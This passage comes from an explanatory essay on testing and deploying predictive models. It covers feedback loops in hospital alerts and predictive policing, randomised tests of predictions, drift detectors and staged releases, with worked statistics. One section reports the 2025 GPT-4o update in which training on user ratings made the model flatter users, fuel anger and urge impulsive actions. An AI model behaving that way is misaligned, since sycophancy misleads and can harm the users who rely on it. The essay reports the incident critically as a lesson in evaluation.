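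| Model | Which cases enter the training data | Police find crime only where they patrol | The bank sees repayment only from people it accepted |
| Outcome | The outcome itself | Patients with a high predicted risk of death get only palliative care, and die | A high interest rate causes a default |

The hospital has three of these loops. Treatment prevents some deteriorations, which is an outcome loop. Treatment can also leave a patient healthier the next morning, when the model scores her again, which is an individual loop. If nurses measure vital signs more often after an alert, the next morning's inputs will change even if her condition does not, which is a feature loop. The hospital has no model loop because it records outcomes for patients with and without a flag.

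For each arrow, the builders should write down who acts, how soon, and where the database will record the action. Wisconsin's education department did not do this when it gave schools a dropout risk score for every pupil in grades 6 to 9, from 2012 to 2023. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department gave schools no guidance on how to act on the scores and did not systematically record what they did. As a result, nobody could trace any change in graduation rates to a particular kind of help.

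Fybish and Susnjak suggest rating a planned system as low, medium or high on how strongly its predictions will change the data and on how serious the consequences will be. The ratings are guesses, so they are most useful for deciding which arrows to test with an experiment. The hospital's outcome loop would rate high on both scales.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions

The builders should also write down whether each prediction is likely to fulfil itself, like the bank's prediction of default, or defeat itself, like the navigation app's. "Self-fulfilling" and "self-defeating" are clearer than "positive" and "negative" feedback, because engineers use those terms for loops that amplify or dampen a change, while other people use them for good and bad effects.

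Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that an effective early warning should be self-defeating, because it helps prevent the outcome it predicts. If the hospital's alerts had no effect on outcomes, its backtest would still be a good guide to the model's accuracy, but the alerts would be useless.

The content of a prediction does not reveal how people will respond to it. Two randomised trials gave doctors information about patients' risk of death, with very different results. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports one of them, with 39 doctors and 15,965 patients. Doctors in one group received warnings about high-risk patients from software that analysed recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Topol's *when medical ai is lifesaving* reports that deaths within 90 days fell by 17% overall and by 31%, or about 7 deaths per 100, among high-risk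 patients. Those figures imply that roughly 23 in 100 high-risk patients died without the warnings and 16 in 100 with them. Anyone who checked the model's calibration only on patients whose doctors received warnings would conclude that it overestimated their risk.

The other trial, REVEAL-HF, showed doctors the 12-month risk of death for patients hospitalized with heart failure. The Hospitalist reports that this changed neither treatment nor outcomes. The two trials differed in their patients, time scales and alerts, so it is hard to know which difference mattered. One plausible explanation is that a long-term risk gave doctors nothing new to do that day.

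A public forecast can also prevent the outcome it predicts. If a government responds to a forecast of many Covid-19 infections by ordering social distancing, the infections may never happen. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) analyses one remedy, which is to forecast infections separately with and without distancing. Publishing these forecasts then doesn't change how many infections would occur under either policy, as long as the forecasts affect infections only through the government's decision. That condition fails if an alarming forecast also persuades people to stay at home. People can check only the forecast for the policy that the government chose.

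### Police patrols that follow their own records

A model loop can distort the data even when only the organisation using the predictions reacts to them. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) showed this with an urn model, in which coloured balls represent past crime records.

The model has one police officer and two districts, A and B. An urn contains a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each in B. Every morning, the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, which happens with probability $\lambda$, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. Nobody records crime in the other district that day.

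Suppose the districts have equal crime and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The first new record is equally likely to come from either district. If it comes from A, the officer will go to A two days out of three until the next record, so that record will come from A with probability two-thirds. The share of patrols eventually settles, but at a random level. Here, every level from 0 to 100% is equally likely, so half the time one district ends up with more than three-quarters of the patrols. With $a$ red and $b$ black balls at the start, the final share follows a Beta$(a, b)$ distribution.

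Starting with more records makes the result less random but no more accurate. Let A's share of the $n$ records be $s = a/n$. The expected share after the next record is

$$s\cdot\frac{a+1}{n+1} + (1-s)\cdot\frac{a}{n+1} = \frac{a+s}{n+1} = s.$$

If past policing left 60 records from district A and 40 from district B, A will on average keep 60% of the patrols forever, even though the districts have the same amount of crime. A's final share will typically be within about five percentage points of 60%.

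The long-run result is more extreme when the areas have different crime rates. If a patrol finds crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B, a fair allocation would send 52.4% of patrols to B. Ensign and colleagues proved that the urn model eventually sends all of them there.

That result is less alarming than it sounds, because the process can be extremely slow. If we ignore random variation, A's and B's records grow so that $b/b_0 = (a/a_0)^{1.1}$, where $a_0$ and $b_0$ are the starting numbers. If each starts with 100 records, B receives two-thirds of the patrols only after about 300,000 new records, which would take one officer nearly 8,000 years to collect. When crime rates are this close, old imbalances and early luck matter much more.

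The process speeds up when districts differ more in crime and when records are deleted sooner. A simulation based on drug crime in Oakland, California, used two districts with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, and each record had a 1% chance of being deleted each round. The busier district should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days it came to receive all of them.

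Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because these records arrive wherever the officer goes. Suppose that reports and the officer's own discoveries have equal weight and both reflect true crime. The busier district's share $x$ then settles where new records arrive in the same proportion as old ones:

$$x = \frac{\lambda_A(1+x)}{\lambda_A(1+x) + \lambda_B(2-x)}.$$

For the two Oakland districts, this gives about 60%, which is still wrong but much closer to 56.7%.

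Ensign and colleagues propose correcting for uneven patrols by discarding a share of each district's patrol discoveries equal to its share of patrols. If 90% of patrols go to A and 10% to B, the police would discard 90% of the records from patrols in A and 10% of those from B. If crime is equal in the two districts, each then contributes 0.09 records per chance to find a crime (0.9 × 0.1 for A and 0.1 × 0.9 for B), so A no longer gains from its extra patrols. Survey researchers make a similar correction, but they keep every response and give less weight to people who were more likely to be sampled. Reports from residents need a separate adjustment because they do not depend on patrols in the same way.

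The researchers also tested the correction on PredPol, a commercial policing system, by filtering its input data without changing its algorithm. Patrol shares varied widely from run to run in the uncorrected simulations, but fluctuated around the correct values once the correction was applied.

The correction depends on several assumptions. The police must know the probability of each patrol, and every district must have some chance of one, since no weighting can recover crimes that nobody looked for. Patrols must not deter crime, because the model holds crime rates fixed. Most importantly, officers must be equally good at finding crime in both districts. If they record twice as many offences in A for the same amount of crime, the corrected urn will still send two-thirds of patrols to A, because the correction removes the distortion from the feedback loop but not the difference in detection.

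Using only residents' reports does not solve this problem either. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá in which districts where victims reported fewer crimes got too few predicted hotspots. It also discusses a field trial in Los Angeles that found no significant racial differences in arrests between days when an algorithm chose the patrol areas and days when human analysts did. The trial is evidence against a large immediate effect, but it compared the algorithm with analysts who may have had the same biases, and it did not test for a feedback loop that builds up over years.

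### Assigning predictions at random

An experiment is the most direct way to find out whether predictions change outcomes. Comparing flagged with unflagged patients will not work, because the model flags patients who are already more likely to deteriorate.

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a test of whether predictions change outcomes. A coin flip decides whether each case gets a "yes" or "no" prediction, regardless of the inputs, so the two groups are alike on average before anyone acts. People act on the predictions as usual, and the testers then compare how often the outcome occurs in each group. The test needs no trained model, so builders can run it while still collecting training data.

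The comparison uses a chi-squared test, which measures how far the groups' outcomes differ from what chance would normally produce. If predictions have no effect, the statistic exceeds 3.841 only 5% of the time. Let $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ be the true outcome rates in the two groups and $S = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1$. With $N$ cases in each group, and outcomes exactly at their average rates, the statistic is

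$$\chi^2 = \frac{2N(\alpha_0-\alpha_1)^2}{S(2-S)}.$$

Setting this equal to 3.841 gives Gower-Winter and Krempl's sample size:

$$N = 3.841 \cdot \frac{S(2-S)}{2(\alpha_0-\alpha_1)^2}.$$

The formula gives about 98 cases per group for rates of 20% and 10%, and about 2,956 per group for rates of 20% and 18%. The second difference is a fifth as large, so the test needs about 30 times as many cases.

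These numbers are too small for planning a real test. The formula puts the typical result exactly at the threshold, so about half of all tests will fall below it and miss a real effect. In statistical terms, the power is only about 50%. The usual minimum is 80%, which requires

$$N \approx (1.96+0.84)^2\cdot\frac{\alpha_0(1-\alpha_0)+\alpha_1(1-\alpha_1)}{(\alpha_0-\alpha_1)^2}.$$

This is about twice as many cases. The last column below shows how long the hospital would need to collect both groups from the 5,000 patients it flags each year.

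| Outcome rates | Per group, about 50% power | Per group, 80% power | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 98 | about 200 | 1 month |
| 20% and 18% | 2,956 | about 6,000 | 2.4 years |

If the alerts halve the risk, a month-long test is enough. If they lower it from 20% to 18%, each group alone needs more patients than the hospital flags in a year. Gower-Winter and Krempl call effects that are too small to detect with the available cases "regions of indistinguishability". With a year's flagged patients, or 2,500 per group, the hospital could reliably detect a fall from 20% to about 17%, but not a much smaller one.

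The hospital should not use the test in its original form, because random predictions would sometimes tell doctors that a dangerously ill patient was safe. It could instead run the model and show the alert for a random half of the patients the model flags. The figures in the table assume this design. It measures the effect of true alerts, which is what the hospital needs to know, but not the harm a false alert might do.

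Predictions can do harm even when the test finds no difference between the groups. If alerts save some patients and lead to harmful treatment for an equal number of others, the overall rates will match. Checking subgroups can help, but each has fewer cases. Doctors who see alerts for some patients may also become more watchful with the rest, which makes the groups more alike. The bank would also have to wait 90 days for its last outcomes, unless it left out the newest loans.

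The results also depend on who takes part in the test. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove limits on how well models generalise when predictions affect a sample, the wider population or both. In the worst case, people in the sample respond to the predictions by making them come true, while the wider population responds by making them false. A test on volunteers from one enthusiastic ward could therefore show the opposite of what would happen across the whole hospital.

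There is little evidence from real use. Gower-Winter and Krempl found no dataset made for this purpose, so they used records from a fashion website that had placed some recommendations at random. They treated the position on the page, left or right, as the "prediction" and a click as the outcome. Position had a statistically significant effect in the men's data ($p = 0.014$) but not in the women's. The men's effect was tiny, and the test detected it in only 52% of samples of 100,000 records. The experiment shows that detecting a small effect takes many records, but it did not test predictions about people.

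### Using past predictions

Where randomising would be unethical, records from an earlier system may help. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) explains when such records can be used to identify the effect of a prediction. The organisation must have saved the predictions along with the inputs and outcomes, and many have not.

Even with saved predictions, it is hard to tell whether predictions change outcomes, because an ordinary model always gives the same score for the same inputs. The records therefore never show what would have happened to a patient with the same inputs but a different score. A statistical model that attributes every difference in outcomes to the inputs can fit the data as well as one that attributes some of the difference to the predictions.

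Past records can show how a new model would affect outcomes if the old system's predictions were partly random. Some systems, for example, add noise to their outputs to protect privacy, so similar people get different predictions by chance. The new model's prediction for each kind of case must also be one that the old system sometimes gave.

If an older warning score triggered an alert at 7 points, the hospital can also compare patients just below and just above that threshold, who should be similar except for the alert. This is another regression discontinuity, like the jump at a language model's training cutoff. It assumes that risk changes smoothly around the threshold and that nothing else happens there, such as an automatic move to a monitored bed. It also needs many cases near the threshold. With 500 patients on each side and a risk of 12% without an alert, the hospital could reliably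 detect only a fall to about 7% or lower. The result applies to borderline patients, and the sickest patients might respond differently.

The remaining method relies on the old model being more complicated than the world. Suppose the outcome depends on an input $x$ and the prediction $\hat{y}$ through

$$y = \alpha x + \beta\hat{y}, \qquad \hat{y} = \gamma x^2 + \xi x.$$

Assuming the relation between $x$ and $y$ would be a straight line without the predictions, any curve in the outcomes must come from $\hat{y}$. If the predictions contain $0.1x^2$ and the outcomes contain $0.02x^2$, then $\beta$ is 0.2. But if the true relation is itself slightly curved, the estimate of $\beta$ will include curvature that the predictions did not cause. The straight-line assumption is hard to check and seems too fragile to justify a medical launch.

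Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested the methods on census data with simulated effects. Including the old prediction as an input helped a model predict outcomes under a new system when one of the conditions held, but made the results worse when none did. They recommend using such estimates for small changes to an existing model, because estimates for larger changes depend more on the assumptions.

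They also calculated the cost of ignoring the effect altogether. If the outcome rises by $\alpha$ for each unit that the prediction rises, a model fitted to the old records has an extra mean squared error of

$$\alpha^2 \times \text{the mean squared difference between old and new predictions}.$$

Suppose a bank raises a borrower's predicted risk by 10 percentage points and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which raises the true risk by 2 points. Then $\alpha = 0.2$. If the bank's new predictions typically differ from the old ones by 10 points, the extra squared error is 0.2² × 0.1² = 0.0004. That would barely change a Brier score, yet a typical borrower's predicted risk would be off by 2 points.

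*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) analysed nearly a decade of data on Wisconsin's statewide dropout scores. The scores ranked pupils accurately by their risk of dropping out, and they may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage. The size of the effect remained uncertain even after many years of statewide use.

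### Simulations and drift detectors

A simulation can explore effects that would take too long or be too dangerous to test on people. Its builders specify how people respond to predictions, then run the system for many rounds and observe the results. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore to compare PredPol with simpler maps of past crime. They varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the crimes included (all crimes or only aggravated assaults) and whether the data included residents' reports.

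The simpler maps created feedback loops, as PredPol did. On average, PredPol led officers to the most crimes in seven of the eight settings, and in six of them it had the smallest racial gap in patrols relative to crime. However, its bias grew faster, so it might have done worse in a longer simulation. In some settings, the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods. Builders should therefore simulate the practice a new system would replace before rejecting the system because of a feedback loop.

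These results depend on the researchers' assumptions. The simulation gave each officer in a neighbourhood a 50% chance of detecting a crime there, and residents everywhere reported 40% of crimes. It treated crimes recorded by Baltimore's police as the true crimes, so any bias in those records carried over into the simulation. In the simulation, patrols prevented no crime. A hospital that simulates its alerts should therefore try several treatment effects, including none, and report which conclusions hold for all of them.

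Drift detectors instead watch incoming data for changes, but most cannot identify the cause. A detector might show that a bank's applicants are getting younger, but not whether the bank's decisions attracted younger applicants or a new university opened nearby.

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues) describes a detector for performative drift, meaning changes caused by predictions. The detector divides cases into bands by one input, such as income, and gives alternate bands opposite predictions, regardless of the model's output. After a set number of cases, it swaps the predictions. If cases in a band become more common each time a swap gives that band a particular prediction, the predictions are probably the cause.

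In simulations, the detector usually found strong effects and handled unrelated changes well, unless these happened more often than the swaps. It must assume that people react before the next swap and that no other change follows the same timetable. It raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs, although the statistical threshold was 1%. It failed completely on credit card data in which 0.17% of cases belonged to the rarer class. An established detector that monitors the model's errors missed the simulated loops every time, because self-fulfilling predictions can make a model look more accurate.

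The researchers have not yet tried their detector on a live system. It requires deliberately wrong predictions, and each simulation used 100,000 cases, equal to two years of admissions at the hypothetical hospital. It would be more realistic to use the detector on a website that can safely show some visitors the wrong film than in a hospital.

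## Releasing in stages: silent runs, limited launches and randomised comparisons

After a backtest, the system has never run on live data, and nobody has acted on its predictions. A staged release introduces live data and real decisions separately, so that a fault affects few people and the builders can work out where it came from.

The team should write down the conditions for going on or rolling back before each stage begins, because later there will be a launch date to defend. The invented hospital's plan might look like this:

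| Stage | Size and length | Go on if | Stop or roll back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent run | All wards, 3 months, nobody sees the scores | Live AUC is within 0.03 of the backtest | The gap is larger and nobody can explain it |
| Small launch | Two wards, 6 weeks | Nurses respond to 80% of alerts within 30 minutes | An alert names the wrong patient, or other patients wait longer for help |
| Randomised comparison | Alerts for a random half of flagged patients, 3 months | Fewer patients deteriorate with alerts, and deaths do not rise | Deaths are clearly higher with alerts |
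| Full launch with a withheld group | Alerts hidden for 10% of flagged patients, reviewed every year | The benefit continues | The benefit disappears, or a guardrail measure gets worse |

The thresholds are judgement calls. The plan should also name the person who can switch the system off at night or on a weekend. If the wards already use an older warning score, it should keep running in the background so that they still have a score to use after a rollback.

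### The silent run

The main purpose of a silent run is to find faults in the live data feed and temporal leakage. Live inputs cannot contain information from the future, so the model loses any advantage it got from leaked features. A three-month silent run at the hospital would include about 625 deteriorations, enough to measure the AUC to within about 0.02.

*Mind the Performance Gap* (2021) divides a drop in AUC into temporal shift, meaning changes in patients or care, and infrastructure shift, meaning differences between the live data and the research database. To separate them, the builders can rebuild the inputs for the silent run's patients from the research database and score them again. Suppose the backtest gave an AUC of 0.76, the silent run gives 0.70 and the rebuilt inputs give 0.74. Then 0.04 of the drop comes from differences between live and stored data, including any leakage,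 and the other 0.02 comes from changes in patients or care, or from chance.

In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe an extreme case from a children's hospital in Toronto. Their model used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which ones would need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on test images from the original dataset but 0.50 in a silent run from August to December 2020, when it flagged every kidney. The new patients were younger and differed in which side was affected, but giving the model age and side raised the AUC only to 0.51.

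The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Once the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.85. The team then retrained the model on both sets of images, and it reached 0.91 in a second silent run. The 0.91 is better evidence than the 0.85, because the team had found the file format fix by trying several ideas on the first run's data. The model still flagged 46% of the kidneys that did not need surgery.

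Most drops in performance are probably smaller. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* reports a modest fall in AUC for a model that predicts death after surgery. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a language-model system that finds side effects of cancer immunotherapy in doctors' notes. For current side effects, its F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, fell from 0.92 on past notes to 0.72 in a three-month silent run on 884 notes.

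The two scores are not quite comparable because the second also includes judgements about the cause of the side effect and how certain the doctor was. But the system had scored 0.92 and 0.93 on those judgements in the past notes, so the different measure probably explains little of the drop. The researchers attribute the drop to changes in documentation and in the mix of cases. Selection may also explain some of it, since they had used the same 263 past notes to pick the best of many configurations.

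A silent run cannot reveal feedback or gaming, because nobody acts on the predictions. It also will not detect that a model relies on signs of what doctors already suspect, such as antibiotic orders, because those orders are in the live data too.

Some predictions also have no outcome to check them against. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) discusses a model that detects structural heart disease from an electrocardiogram, a cheap recording of the heart's electrical activity. Only patients who also had an expensive ultrasound scan have a confirmed diagnosis. A hospital that ran the model silently on everyone with an electrocardiogram could not check most of the results unless it paid to scan a random sample.

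Published silent runs rarely deal with such problems. In *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (*Nature Health*, 2026), Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues screened 891 articles and found 75 silent runs published since 2015. The great majority reported AUC, precision, sensitivity and similar measures. Far fewer checked the model's outputs against what was clinically true of the patients, and those checks varied widely in thoroughness. The studies also included relatively little about how staff would use the system. The review may have missed some studies, because researchers also call silent runs "shadow trials" and several other names.

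Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) adds that no formal guidelines for silent trials exist, though an international project called CANAIRI is preparing some. Until then, a hospital can have doctors read a sample of flagged and unflagged charts, and ask the nurses who will receive the alerts what they would do with them. Both steps are simple, but many of the 75 studies did not report them.

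### The small launch

A small launch is the first chance to see what people do with the predictions. If the hospital has 20 wards of equal size, two of them might get about 58 alerts in six weeks. A fault that affects one alert in 20 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in that time, but a fault that affects one in 1,000 has only a 6% chance. About 12 of the 58 patients would deteriorate without alerts and six with them, which is too few to show whether the alerts work. The hospital should judge this stage by whether alerts reach the right nurse, how quickly she responds and what she stops doing to respond. It should include one ward that did not volunteer.

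Online companies usually combine the small launch with an A/B test, in which a random few users get the new version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a test that led to the wrong decision. In April 2025 the company had an update ready for GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. Another change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A reward signal is a score that the model learns to raise during training.

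The offline tests generally looked good, and the few users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though their main concern was its tone and style. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI had to weigh the good offline and A/B results against the expert testers' unease, and it decided to launch the model.

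The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. The model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Engineers changed its system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

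In its first statement, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". But the problem was clear within three days of launch, so a longer test with the same measures might not have helped. The measures were a more serious weakness, because OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update had trained the model to earn better ratings, so the tests were partly measuring what the model had been trained to improve.

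OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to give hands-on testing more weight. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. Most importantly, it committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when A/B test results look good. If that rule had existed in April, the testers' unease might have stopped the launch.

### The randomised comparison

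This stage measures whether acting on the predictions improves outcomes. Joshi and colleagues argue that deploying a model is an intervention on patients, so evidence of accuracy is not enough.

Trials of alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, are a good reason to randomise. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) write in *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* that seven of ten earlier non-randomised trials reported better patient outcomes. Three randomised trials were less encouraging, and the alerts may have harmed some groups of patients.

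Li and colleagues ran their own trial at a hospital in Nanjing. When a blood test indicated kidney injury, software randomly determined whether the patient's doctors received a message. The analysis included 1,123 patients with alerts and 1,085 without. The alerts changed how doctors treated patients. Within two days, 82.6% of the alert group received new intravenous fluids, compared with 61.8% of the others. Doctors gave anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can damage the kidneys, to 5% of the alert group and 11% of the others.

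Yet the patients' kidney function was no better. In the alert group, 19.9% died in hospital, compared with 17.7% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a small launch, the hospital would have seen doctors reading the alerts and treating more patients, and might have called it a success. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and also found no reduction in deaths, although kidney injuries got worse in fewer patients.

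**Choosing the outcome.** An alert can change how doctors record an outcome without changing the outcome itself. In the Nanjing trial, doctors recorded kidney injury in the discharge records of 49.9% of the alert group and 27.3% of the group without alerts, although every patient in both groups met the laboratory definition. Someone relying on the discharge records would have wrongly concluded that alerts nearly doubled the rate of kidney injury.

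The invented hospital has a similar problem because its proxy counts transfers to intensive care, and a good alert may prompt a transfer that saves the patient's life. The hospital should therefore also compare guardrail measures, such as deaths.

Randomising only the patients whom the model flags allows a much smaller trial, because alerts can't help anyone else. A trial of all admissions would compare a deterioration rate of 5% with one of 4%, and would need about 6,700 patients in each group for the usual 80% power. A trial of flagged patients needs about 200 in each group. Three months would provide about 625 flagged patients in each group, enough to detect a fall in their deterioration rate from 20% to 14%.

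The hospital will want to check the results before the trial ends in case the alerts are doing harm, but repeated checks raise the risk of a false positive. Ten evenly spaced checks, each with a 5% false-positive rate, produce at least one false positive about 19% of the time. The plan should set the number of checks in advance and require stronger evidence at each one than a single check would need.

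Few medical AI products seem to have reached this stage. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by 5 December 2025. They found registered trials for 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%), posted results for 12 and peer-reviewed publications for 12. Only three devices (0.2%) had a trial whose main outcome matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or readmission. Of the 34 trials, 28 measured accuracy or another indirect outcome, and 25 had 500 participants or fewer.

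Probably more than three devices have been tested on patient outcomes. The researchers found registered trials through links on the FDA's summary pages, some of which were not fully accessible, and they did not search systematically for unregistered studies. But even if they missed nine out of ten such devices, only about 2% of all the devices would have been tested this way. It is harder to say how much of this lack of testing is a failing. Radiology accounts for 78% of the devices, and a trial that counts deaths may be more than is needed for software that only measures something on a scan. The study also did not compare these devices with ones that do not use AI.

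Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that developers study at least 500 patients in real clinical use around the time of authorisation, and at least 2,000 in later outcome trials. A fixed minimum is crude because the number needed depends on which patients are counted. For the invented hospital, 2,000 flagged patients would be plenty, but 2,000 ordinary admissions would be far too few.

### Randomising patients, wards or weeks

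Randomising by patient gives the most precise result for a given number of patients, but it is vulnerable to spillover, which occurs when the treatment of one group affects the other. The same nurses care for patients with and without alerts. Suppose the alerts reduce a patient's risk from 20% to 10%, but also make nurses more watchful in general, so that patients whose alerts are hidden get 30% of the benefit. The risk for those patients would be 17%, and the hospital would measure a benefit of 7 percentage points instead of 10.

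Spillover can also exaggerate the benefit. Nurses may rush to patients with alerts and neglect the rest, or start to treat the absence of an alert as a sign of safety. If this raised the risk for patients with hidden alerts to 22%, the measured benefit would be 12 points. In Nanjing, the large difference in treatment between the groups suggests that spillover was limited, at least in what doctors ordered.

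Randomising by ward reduces spillover because most nurses work on one ward, though doctors often cover several. The disadvantage is that patients on the same ward resemble each other and share the same staff, so each additional patient adds less information. With $m$ patients per ward and a correlation of $\rho$ between the outcomes of patients on the same ward, the hospital needs more patients by a factor of

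$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

If each of 20 wards has 250 flagged patients a year and $\rho$ is 0.01, the factor is about 3.5. A year's 5,000 flagged patients then provide as much information as 1,430 patients randomised individually. The hospital could reliably detect a fall from 20% to about 14%, whereas if it randomised by patient it could detect a fall to about 17%. With only 20 wards, the two groups may also differ by chance, for example if most of the surgical wards end up in the same group.

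The third option is to randomise by time, switching alerts on in some weeks and off in others. This works well if the effect stops as soon as the alerts do. If nurses keep the habits they learned in the "on" weeks, the two kinds of week will look too similar. Longer periods reduce this problem but leave fewer periods to compare.

In a stepped-wedge trial, wards start using the system one after another in random order and then keep it. *Care Bundle for Acute Kidney Injury in Cardiac Patients* mentions one such trial of kidney injury alerts, in which recognition of the condition improved and hospital stays were shorter, but deaths within 30 days did not fall. Because more wards have the system later in the trial, the analysis has to account for anything else that changes over time, such as a flu season.

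On online platforms, a change tested on some users can spill over to others. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, discuss long experiments that gave some people a chronological feed instead of one ranked by predicted interest. These experiments measured the effects only on people reading the feed, not on those who write the posts.

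The groups in a test can also affect each other through the model. A recommendation system that keeps learning during the test may learn from both groups, so that each version benefits from data the other produced. Keeping the data separate prevents this, but as Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, the version under test may then learn from different data than it would have after launch.

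### Full launch with a withheld group

After a successful comparison, the hospital can launch everywhere but go on hiding the alerts for a random few flagged patients. The withheld group shows whether the benefit lasts and can reveal effects that were too slow for a three-month comparison. (It also provides data for retraining that the alerts have not influenced directly.)

Most field evidence on slow effects comes from online platforms. Sigerson and colleagues gathered 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities to discuss it. Typical tests on these platforms last from three days to three months. The paper lists several cases in which a longer test gave a different picture:

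| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality checks from its ranking | Posts seen up about 0.4% after 1 month | Activity lower after 2 years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after 3 weeks | Watch time higher after 3 months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell at first | Time spent higher after a year |
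| Pinterest added notification badges | Daily users up 7% | Daily users up 2.5% |

In the first three cases the sign changed, so a company that decided on the early result would have made the wrong choice. The participants thought such reversals were rare and that published work exaggerates how common they are because they are interesting. At Netflix, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests, but two months is too short to reveal a reversal like the one at Facebook that took up to two years. Companies also stop tests that go badly, so there is little evidence about how those tests would have turned out.

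As a test runs longer, the measured effect changes in size more often than it changes in sign. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on the number of daily users can take about a month to reach half its final size. If it approaches that size along an exponential curve, a two-week test will show only 29% of the final effect, and a three-month test will show 88%.

Even a long test can miss a loss if it measures only the users who stay. Simionato, Wang and Tonon (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects*, point out that a change can look good at first and neutral later, yet still lose value. Suppose an annoying feature drives away 100 of 1,000 equally active users and the other 900 behave as before. Activity per remaining user is unchanged, but the platform has lost 10% of its activity. The comparison should therefore include everyone originally assigned to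 each group.

**The cost to the hospital.** If the hospital hides 500 of its 5,000 alerts in a year, it should expect 100 deteriorations among those 500 patients (20%) and 450 among the other 4,500 (10%). The standard error of the 10-point difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{500} + \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{4500}} \approx 0.018,$$

or about 1.8 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 6 to 14 points. The price is about 50 patients who deteriorate and would not have done so if a nurse had seen the alert.

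The case for withholding alerts from some patients is that nobody knows in advance whether an alert helps. The kidney alerts in Nanjing changed treatment without measurably helping patients, and an earlier trial of such alerts found more deaths in some hospitals. A hospital that launches alerts for everybody may use a harmful system for years without finding out. The ethics board in Nanjing waived consent because it considered the risk minimal and contacting patients an intervention in itself.

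That reasoning is much weaker after a successful comparison. The hospital then has good evidence that hiding alerts harms people, so it can no longer call the risk minimal. The patients have not agreed to take part, and most of the benefit goes to future patients. Many doctors would also object to hiding a warning that the computer has already produced about one of their patients.

A silent run can harm more patients than a comparison that withholds alerts from one group. A three-month silent run withholds about 1,250 alerts, and if the alerts halve the risk, about 125 of those patients deteriorate unnecessarily. Yet Adelaide University quotes one of the review's authors calling silent trials "a low-risk way to test technology". Whether withholding alerts is acceptable depends on what the hospital knows at the time, as well as on how many patients are harmed. During the silent run, the hospital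 has no evidence that the alerts help, and the patients get the care they would have had anyway.

Withholding alerts is easiest to defend early, before evidence of their benefit accumulates. Detecting a small effect also does more harm than detecting a large one, because the trial must withhold more alerts. A trial with 80% power to detect a fall in the deterioration rate from 20% to 10% withholds about 200 alerts and leads to about 20 extra deteriorations. Detecting a fall from 20% to 18% means withholding about 6,000 alerts and leads to about 120 extra deteriorations.

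The hospital can reduce the harm in several ways. Hiding 250 alerts a year instead of 500 would halve the number of extra deteriorations to 25 and raise the standard error only to 2.6 points, still small enough to confirm a 10-point benefit. The hospital could hide alerts only for patients just above the threshold, who are at lower risk, though it would learn nothing about the sickest. Or it could stop hiding alerts after a year and resume only when the model, the treatment or the patients change substantially.

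A staged launch can sometimes avoid the dilemma. If the hospital has enough trainers to prepare only two wards a month, most wards must wait anyway. If it chooses the order at random, it can compare the wards that have started with those still waiting, without withholding any alert it was ready to send.

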